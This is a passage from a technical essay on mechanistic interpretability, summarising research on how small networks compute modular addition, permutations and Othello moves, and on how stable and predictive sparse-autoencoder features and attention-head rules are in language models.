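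Both algorithms have short descriptions, but many of the networks seem to use neither. In these experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for future study, so this work doesn't establish whether they also have short descriptions.

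### Is there one algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each and examined the signals entering the ReLU units, one frequency at a time. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than lying on the rim, as they would with a clock. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

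Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the disc. It assumes that each first-layer unit receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. If the two waves always have the same phase, the signals fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the signals form a torus, the surface of a ring. The signals also formed a torus in networks that received the two encodings side by side instead of added together. Adding the torus's coordinates for a to those for b produces the disc, so they count both as versions of one structure.

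This finding is compatible with the earlier measurements. Zhong and colleagues measured final scores and how sensitive those scores were to the inputs, and the two kinds of network differed greatly on both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compared an earlier stage of the computation. Two networks can match at that stage and differ later, so whether they use the same algorithm depends on the level of description.

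McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract account, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders after division by 6 and by 11 identify any number below 66. For example, only 37 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 4 when divided by 11. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it responds only to the remainder after division by 6. Because 67 is prime, it has no such divisors, so in a network that adds modulo 67, a unit with frequency 11 responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers a little, and combining the frequencies leaves only one.

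The number of frequencies needed grows very slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for randomly chosen frequencies. By their formula, six are enough for addition modulo 113 to give a 95% probability that the right answer's score beats every wrong answer's by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus of a million, 14 are enough, while a lookup table would have a trillion entries. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

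One-layer networks without a trainable input encoding use every available frequency, all 56 of them for a modulus of 113. Adding either a trainable encoding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies used, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

McCracken and colleagues also correct a detail of the original account. They found that the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b fits the first layer well in every architecture they tried, whereas Nanda and colleagues had fitted the units with formulas that contain products of waves. Fitting the later layers of deeper transformers does require terms in a + b.

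The approximate remainder theorem fits more networks than the clock or the pizza because it is less specific. For instance, it would not predict whether a network fails when a and b are opposite each other on a circle. The evidence may not single out one account, as with the XOR networks that several mechanisms fitted equally well. Here, though, every candidate is short, and the disagreement is over which description is right and at what level.

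### Combining shuffles

The same kind of dispute arose over a harder task, combining shuffles of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another is equivalent to doing a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single equivalent one, so a lookup table would have 14,400 entries. The shuffles form a group called S₅, and addition modulo 113 is the operation of a simpler group.

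Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and combine shuffles by multiplying their matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same set-up and "came to different conclusions". In their account, the units respond to cosets, families of shuffles such as "all those that move the first card to third place".

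Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In the main example, the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. This connects the two accounts because the shuffles that move one given vector onto another form a coset.

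Each unit corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors. It lowers a candidate answer's score in proportion to how closely the two vectors align after the candidate and the inputs have moved them. For the right answer, the pairs that align best are pairs of identical vectors. The units for those pairs output zero, so the right answer does not receive the largest deductions.

The definition "evenly spaced vectors that a matrix permutes" is short, though even further from everyday language than a cosine. To show that it was also a better explanation than the earlier ones, Wu and colleagues used a method that converts explanations into proofs.

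### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no ReLU units, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest usually dominates. The head then copies the number it attends to. The features here can be described in everyday terms, since "larger numbers get more attention" needs no new concept.

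The proof consists of a program that calculates a percentage from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the percentage never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for it. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. If the explanation is wrong, the proof remains valid but guarantees a lower accuracy.

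The simplest program tries every input. It needs no explanation of how the network works and gives the exact accuracy, but takes a very long time. Because the head takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on inputs that mix them. A shorter proof uses this to skip the mixed inputs. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained numbers rounded to a power of two.

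| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group together all sufficiently small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The first step lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points and made the proof about four million times shorter. After that, small reductions in length lowered the guarantee much more. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the explanation was more accurate, that is, when the network's attention really did depend only on the size of the number.

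The last column counts how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given everything the proof assumes about its structure. By my count, the network has 8,320 weights, so the proof that assumes the most structure still leaves about half that many numbers unexplained. "Attend to the largest and copy it" is a very short explanation, but it leaves out how the weights do the copying. Gross and colleagues could not shorten that part of the proof, and they suggest this is because they don't understand it.

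### Why noise lengthens a proof

After subtracting what the explanation covers, researchers are left with small numbers that look random. In practice these mostly cancel out. If 10,000 of them are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 1. In a proof, researchers can't assume this cancellation without giving a reason for it, so they have to allow for the worst case, a sum of 100. If the same happens in four matrices that the network multiplies together, the estimate can be up to 100⁴, or 100 million, times too large.

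Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention pattern, which comes from multiplying four matrices. The product is very simple, with a main component about 600 times as large as the next. But when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out and measuring the errors directly, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers.

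Noise therefore adds to the work of checking a ruleset, and even a short ruleset can take a lot of work to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the proof method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues obtained a proof that runs three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Using only the two earlier explanations, they could not prove a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair. Their explanation is the best of the three by this measure, but it is still incomplete for more than half of the networks. Wu and colleagues also describe work on modular addition by Yip and co-authors, who showed that the ReLU units together approximate an integral, much as a sum of thin strips approximates the area under a curve. Yip's team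 used this to bound the network's error with far less computation.

### Othello

In the board game Othello, players place discs on 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves.

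A network trained on Othello games has some internal features that people can easily name, such as "this square holds my disc". Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and that their board features were very similar.

How the network works out what is on each square is less clear. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence of many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. The network also repeatedly strengthened and weakened the same board features from layer to layer. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also has a single succinct algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the local rules. Researchers have reported similar collections of rules in language models that do arithmetic.

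The rules of Othello are short, so one might expect the network to have a short algorithm too. But, as with parity, the rules are short only in the right vocabulary. If they may refer to "the next square in this direction", three rules with six atom occurrences define a legal move:

- a line is trapped if the next square holds an opponent's disc and the one after it holds the player's own;
- a line is also trapped if the next square holds an opponent's disc and a trapped line starts from there;
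- a move is legal if the square is empty and a trapped line starts from it in some direction.

If every rule must name its squares, as in "if A1 is empty, B1 holds an opponent's disc and C1 holds the player's own, A1 is legal", each combination of starting square, direction and number of trapped discs needs its own rule. That makes 960 rules with 4,364 conditions in total, counting repeats. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no direct way to apply one rule to a square chosen at run time, so it may have to store something like this full set of rules. A comment on the post by Lin and colleagues makes a similar argument, that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do.

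A collection of local rules can therefore have a short description if all the rules are copies of one pattern. The description would give the pattern once and say which squares, directions and distances it applies to. If the rules are irregular, with different exceptions in different parts of the board, they would have to be described in a long list. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes the network with rules that share a pattern. Each rule is true when a certain number of discs need to flip in a certain direction before the line reaches a certain square. If such rules predicted most of the network's units, a template would replace the long list, but the units might still have exceptions that take many more rules to describe.

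Longer training might also change what Othello-GPT learns. The modular-addition network had only memorised answers early in training, and another reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues suggested looking into grokking in Othello-GPT as well.

### Names and short descriptions

Othello-GPT's board features have everyday names, but researchers have not found a short description of how the network computes them. A few lines of mathematics describe most of what the modular addition networks do, even though their features have no everyday names. Evidence that people have no word for a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature has no short definition, or vice versa.

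These examples don't show how often unnamed features have short definitions, because researchers chose the tasks for their known structure. Mathematicians had studied sines, cosines and groups of shuffles long before anyone found them in a network. Even closely related tasks can lack such known structure. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that other operations in modular arithmetic would be hard to analyze exactly, because not all of them have known analytical algorithms. They instead measured how strongly a few frequencies dominated the weights.

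Knowing the mathematics also affects what researchers recognise as a feature. Nanda and colleagues could find the five frequencies because a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into waves, makes them stand out. Without it, the weights would have looked like thousands of unrelated numbers. Some of what Gross and colleagues had to treat as noise may also have a short definition, in terms nobody has tried yet.

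## Observation of language models: whether their features form a stable vocabulary

Researchers try to learn a list of a language model's features from its activations, because they have no ready-made list of likely features as they did for modular addition. Any rules written in terms of the model's own features depend on the learned list. If a second attempt on the same model produces a different list, rules based on the first may reflect the method as much as the model.

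### Why single units make poor atoms

The simplest atoms would be statements about single units, such as "unit 12 is active". But *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) explains that units seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that one unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things. One hypothesis is that this comes from *superposition*, in which the network stores each feature as a direction across many units and so can hold more features than it has units.

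Two units can hold three features this way. Suppose the features are "cooking", "law" and "football", and their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network projects the activations onto its direction and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU unit does. A text about cooking alone correctly gives a reading of 1 for cooking and 0 for the other two. But the first unit has the value −0.5 for both law and football, so a test of that unit alone cannot distinguish them.

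The arrangement fails when features occur together. A text about cooking and law gives a reading of only 0.5 for each topic. For a text about all three topics, the directions cancel out, so the activations are the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time. Budd and colleagues cite a toy model by Elhage and co-authors in which superposition arose in response to this kind of sparsity.

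### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It takes the list of activations x at one place in the model, for one token (a word or part of a word), and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first line is the *encoder*. It gives one number for each latent, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second line is the *decoder*. Each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

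‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x)),

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and S penalises codes that are not sparse, for instance by adding up the latents' activations. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest activations for each token (TopK) or an average of K per token across a batch (BatchTopK).

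Each latent then supplies an atom, such as "latent 17 is active". People or language models interpret a latent by looking at the texts where it is active and describing what they have in common. Budd and colleagues mention a well-known case in which one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers could use it to make the model talk about the bridge incessantly.

### Do larger lists contain the smaller ones?

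An ideal list of latents would be unique (there is only one such list), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its entries break down into simpler ones). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the entries of such a list *canonical* and test whether SAEs find them. They used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model that represents each token with 768 numbers at that layer. Two more SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, were trained on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

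Leask and colleagues' first method, *stitching*, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. This is possible because the decoder's output is a sum with one term per latent. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice. These *reconstruction* latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them.

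Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest neighbour was about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues moved from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, and the error fell on average at each step.

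The smaller lists are therefore incomplete, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size. All eight GPT-2 SAEs have different sizes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger list from that of a new training run. A second SAE with 768 latents might also have some that the first lacks.

### Blue squares and Einstein

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two active latents to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and needs only one active latent for the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents,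 although they contain no new information.

Rules can use either vocabulary, but their length depends on which one they use. "Blue square" takes two atoms from the list of six and one from the list of nine, while "blue" takes one atom from the first list and three from the second ("blue circle, blue square or blue triangle"). The gap grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten three-valued attributes need 30 separate latents or 59,049 combined ones, and "blue" then takes 19,683 of the combined atoms. If an SAE combined every attribute this way, a grade 1 feature would become a grade 3 feature even though the model had not changed.

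To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. They took the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and rewrote each as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

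Leask and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to match descriptions of meta-latents to the latent they came from. It chose the right latent from five options in 73% of 1,000 cases, while guessing would have been right in 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

These breakdowns don't fully define the latents, because the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in their directions. Almost half of what distinguishes one latent from another is missing. Some of the parts are also odd. The latent for the Android operating system includes "Californian cities", and the one for rugby includes "words starting with R". The meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint, so its entries may also be combinations. The experiment gives good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show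 which features are.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs also divide broad latents into narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and co-authors, in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII within base64 text. If the three cover everything the old one did, splitting makes a ruleset only slightly longer. It needs one new definition, which builds the predicate "base64" from three atoms, and other rules can then use that predicate as before.

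*Feature absorption* does more damage, because the broad latent stays in the list but develops exceptions. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. If other latents respond specifically to "short" and "small", the broad latent can stop being active on those two words, so that it now represents "starts with S, except for short and small".

The sparsity penalty alone can cause this, as Jin and colleagues proved for a simple case with two latents. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" as two directions at right angles, with activations of 3 and 4 whenever "short" appears. An SAE that kept them separate would incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. If the "short" latent instead pointed in the combined direction, it could produce the same reconstruction by itself, with an activation and penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. TopK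 training leads to the same result because the freed slot can go to another latent that reduces the error.

With absorption, a short description of a latent can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Someone who reads "starts with S" will expect the latent to be active on "short", but it may not be. The exceptions depend on which other latents are in the list, so they follow no rule that a reader could guess. An exact definition of the original concept needs the broad latent plus every latent that has absorbed part of it. Overwriting the narrow "short" latent also removes the information that the word starts with S, so the effect on the model may differ from what a reader would expect from that latent's description.

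### Different seeds, different lists

Training an SAE twice from different random starting weights, or *seeds*, shows whether it finds the same latents each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs differing only in their seed learn different features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* and try to measure where the runs disagree.

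Researchers comparing SAEs first have to decide when two latents count as the same. They can compare the latents' directions, the inputs on which they are active, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can share a direction and never be active on the same input, or have perfectly matching activations and directions at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations without error. Leask and colleagues had compared latents by direction. They checked the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs and found that, for similarities above 0.5, directions and activation patterns agreed closely.

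To compare whole lists of latents, Suvorikova and colleagues used *optimal transport*, which finds the plan with the lowest total penalty for moving one set of piles onto another. Each latent is a pile, and its size is the latent's *energy*, its average squared activation as a share of the total. The penalty per unit of energy moved from latent j in one SAE to latent k in the other is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is 1 if their activations are proportional and 0 if they are never active together. The plan may divide a pile among several latents, so it can represent one latent splitting into several.

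In one pair of SAEs for a very small language model, for example, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's total. The second seems to cover most of what the first does and much more, so calling them the same atom would be only partly right.

The larger comparison covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents and five seeds each. The most energetic latents, which together held about half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement. The least energetic, with about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. Relative to their energy, the least energetic latents therefore disagreed almost five times as much as the most energetic ones, or more. Latents can have low energy because they are active rarely or only weakly.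 Rules about unusual cases would tend to need rarely active latents, so those rules may be the hardest to reproduce.

These results don't give the percentage of latents that two SAEs share. The calculation smooths the transport plan, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives a total above zero, and the totals depend on the amount of smoothing and on the texts. In the smallest model, the total for the same SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals, but Suvorikova and colleagues found no reliable difference of this kind in the larger models when they used ten seeds.

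### What the reconstruction misses

Adding latents reduces the error only slowly. Leask and colleagues report the figures below for GPT-2 small. *Loss recovered* measures how well the model predicts the next token when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The scale runs from 0%, when the activations at that layer are set to zero, to 100%, when the reconstruction does as well as the original activations.

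| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first doubling of the list of latents cuts the error by 18% and the last by only 6%. If every further doubling also cut it by 6%, halving the remaining error would take about twelve more doublings and a list of some 400 million latents. Allowing more latents to be active at once would reduce the error sooner, but anyone explaining a single token would then have to read more than the current 40 or so latents.

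Loss recovered is a generous measure because its zero point is the loss when a layer's activations are set to zero, which does enormous harm. If doing so raised the loss by 7, for instance, a score of 98% would still leave the loss 0.14 higher, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 13% less probability than before.

An SAE's reconstructions can recover the loss completely and still change the model's output, because the loss measures how well the model predicts real text, not whether its predictions stay the same. Jin and colleagues measured both on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents. Most types of SAE recovered the loss completely, but they reached only about 96% on a score that compares the full set of predicted probabilities with the original ones, where zeroing the activations counts as 0% and no change as 100%. Their reconstructions therefore changed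 the model's predictions without making them worse on average.

Part of an SAE's error comes from using one vocabulary for all inputs. Budd and colleagues compared SAEs with the most general autoencoder of a related kind, which divides the activations into regions and uses the best few directions for each. It is more accurate, but its third number, for example, may have unrelated meanings in different regions. An SAE gives up some of that accuracy to keep each latent's direction the same everywhere. The remaining error therefore doesn't necessarily consist of features the SAE has yet to find.

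A list of separate directions can also miss how features are related. Engels and co-authors, cited by Leask and colleagues, found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructed activations form a circle for the names of the weekdays. A list can have one latent for each day, but it then doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. As with modular addition, a ruleset for "n days after this day" would then need 49 entries, one for each pair of a day and a shift from 0 to 6. If the vocabulary instead includes the angle around the circle as a single two-dimensional feature, one rule is enough, "turn by n sevenths of a circle".

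### Testing the descriptions

A verbal description of a latent is useful in a rule only if a reader can tell from it when the latent is active. Jin and colleagues tested this with language models. For each of 128 latents, they gave one model 15 passages where the latent was active, and it wrote a description of at most 30 words. A second model, GPT-5-mini, used the description to predict whether the latent would be active anywhere in each of 15 new passages. For most types of SAE, about 92% or 93% of the predictions were right.

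To check the method, three people repeated both steps for 30 latents. Their yes/no predictions matched the model's 97% of the time, but the scores for individual latents agreed less closely (correlation 0.74). So the average score seems dependable, but the score of any particular latent is less so.

The significance of the 93% score depends on how often the latents are active in the test passages. One printed example concerns a latent for round or circular shapes, and five of its 15 passages mention such shapes. If the latent is active on only those five, always answering "no" would score 67%. Another passage in the same set refers to the "eleventh round" of a motorcycle series. A latent for the shape would be inactive there, while a latent for the word "round" would be active, so a single passage like this tests the description better than a dozen on unrelated topics.

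Errors also add up when a rule tests several latents. If a rule has five latents, each prediction is right 93% of the time, and the errors are independent, a reader would judge all five correctly about 70% of the time. The test also covers only whether a latent is active somewhere in a passage, not on which word or how strongly.

An experiment by Heap and co-authors, described by Budd and colleagues, raises a more basic doubt. Heap and co-authors trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the latents got description scores very similar to those from a trained model. This is plausible, because even a random network receives different inputs for different words, and a latent that picks out one word is easy to describe. A good score therefore shows that people can name the latent, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. Studies of SAEs need a random network for comparison,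 as do studies of alignment maps, which have also matched untrained networks to an algorithm.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained so that broad latents keep their meaning. The most widely used design is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and co-authors, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) explains that training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested lists of latents, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and so on up to the full list. Each shorter list has to reconstruct the activations without help from later latents. If a broad latent in the shortest list were inactive on "short", and the latent for "short" came later, the shortest list would reconstruct that word badly.

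Jin and colleagues instead added a penalty that looks across many inputs at once. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar direction and adds up the sizes of their activations over a whole batch:

ρ² · (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖),

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative) and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations. Take the earlier example and suppose that a batch has 100 words starting with S, four of which are "short". With separate latents, the ordinary sparsity penalty is 100 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 316. With absorption it is 96 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 308, so absorption wins. The sum of the two norms reverses the order, with 30 + 8 = 38 for separate latents and 29.4 + 10 = 39.4 for absorption. The factor ρ² widens the gap, because directions at right angles incur no penalty at all, whereas the absorbed latent has a similarity of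 0.6 to the broad one.

Jin and colleagues compared four designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each with five seeds. The designs included C2R (their own method), the Matryoshka SAE, and OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar directions. In the table, *absorption* is how often a broad latent is inactive because a more specific latent is active in its place, and *overlap* is the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour.

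| SAE | Absorption | Overlap | Latents per concept | Description score | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 1.10 | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 1.07 | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.10 | 1.06 | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| C2R | 6.6% | 0.10 | 1.04 | 93.1% | 96.3% |

All three new designs reduce absorption by more than half. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R to the Matryoshka SAE because C2R preserves the model's predictions better, but the difference on this score is only 0.3 percentage points, and the Matryoshka SAE has the least absorption. The differences in splitting (latents per concept) are small compared with the variation between seeds. The description scores hardly change, which suggests that this test doesn't detect absorption well. A latent that is inactive on a few words will pass if the test doesn't include those words.

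Five seeds can produce the same rates with different latents. A method could absorb 6.6% of cases every time, with the exceptions in different places. Martin-Linares and Ling worked on this problem more directly. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the latents that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions, and used them as the core of the next SAE. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had stayed in the core through the last two rounds. However, each round copied the core's encoder directions and froze them, so the rounds were not independent. It is encouraging that the 197 latents remained useful when the rest of the SAE changed, but a different starting SAE might have led to a different core.

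*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the relation between broad and narrow latents into the SAE. Each narrow latent can be active only when its broader parent is. For example, a latent for the name "Lily" could never be active while its parent, a latent for female names, was inactive, so that exception can't arise. The constraint also gives a ruleset some structure, since "if the child is active, so is the parent" holds on every input.

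But such a rule doesn't show that the two latents are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a parent latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that appeared to have a child latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was also weakly active on those two words for no evident reason. Another parent had no interpretable meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so many latents qualified as its children. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. Their SAE produced more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did, though some pairs in its tree still fail the second condition.

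### Faults of the tool and facts about the model

Some of these problems clearly come from the SAEs. When researchers train two SAEs on the same model activations with different seeds, any difference between the feature lists comes from the SAE training. Most absorption also seems to come from the SAEs, because it fell from 19% to between 4% and 8% when only the training method changed. Description scores that are as high for random networks as for trained ones aren't evidence of what a model has learned.

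The circle of weekdays is a better candidate for a fact about the model, because it describes how activations are arranged, not which latents a particular SAE chose. Some of the unexplained error comes from lists that are too short and from the requirement to use the same directions everywhere, and some may come from features of the model that no short sum of directions can express. Nobody yet knows how much comes from each source. The instability of SAEs does not show that the model itself lacks a fixed set of features. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and conclude only that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find them.

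Uniqueness may not matter much for writing rules. The lists of six and nine latents for coloured shapes are different, but the latents in each can be defined in a few words using the other, so a short ruleset in one has a fairly short translation in the other. Being translatable is a weaker requirement than finding the same latents every time. Translation fails for novel latents, such as "make sure", which the smaller list cannot express, and it becomes long when one list combines many attributes. A useful test of an SAE vocabulary would therefore be how long the definitions are when it is used to define the latents of a second SAE.

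Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one that suits the task. That is reasonable for detecting or changing a particular behaviour. But it adds a degree of freedom to a claim of mechanism faithfulness, because a researcher who tries ten SAEs and reports the one with the shortest rules has partly selected the result. Repeating the analysis with new seeds would show how much of the ruleset stays the same.

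People who already know which concept they are looking for may not need an SAE. A *linear probe* learns a single direction from labelled examples, such as words that do and don't start with S. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, when labels are available, probes and other simple classifiers trained on the raw activations often match or outperform SAE latents. But a probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. When the model's features match no human concept, a ruleset needs atoms that nobody had in mind, and SAEs can supply candidates.

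## Observation of language models: how well rules over features predict them

Suppose we accept one list of latents as atoms, although another training run might have produced a different list. We can then ask how many rules over those atoms it takes to predict what a language model does. Most attempts to answer this cover either one small part of a model on all inputs or the whole model on a single input.

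### Writing an attention head as rules

At each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up what it copies from each token in proportion to its weight. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, rewrote this computation in terms of latents, using one SAE for the head's inputs and another for its outputs. The activation of an output latent u at token t is then

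u(t) = σ( Σᵢ a(t,i) · Σₖ fₖ(i) · value(k) ).

Here σ sets negative totals to zero, a(t,i) is the weight that token t gives to token i, and fₖ(i) is the activation of input latent k at token i. The number value(k) measures how strongly k raises or lowers u. The attention weights also depend on latents:

a(t,i) is proportional to exp( Σ Σ f_q(t) · fₖ(i) · attn(q,k) ),

where the sums run over every *query* latent q at the current token and every *key* latent k at token i. The numbers value(k) and attn(q,k) come from the weights of the model and the SAEs, so they are the same for every text. If both are high, u tends to be active whenever k occurs earlier and q occurs now, and that can serve as a general rule.

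Friedman and colleagues call this a *skip-gram* rule. In their example, "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", a Canadian city earlier in the text and "speaks" at the current token make "English" more likely as the next word. An *absence* rule makes a word less likely, as Montreal does to "English" in "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English". A *counting* rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

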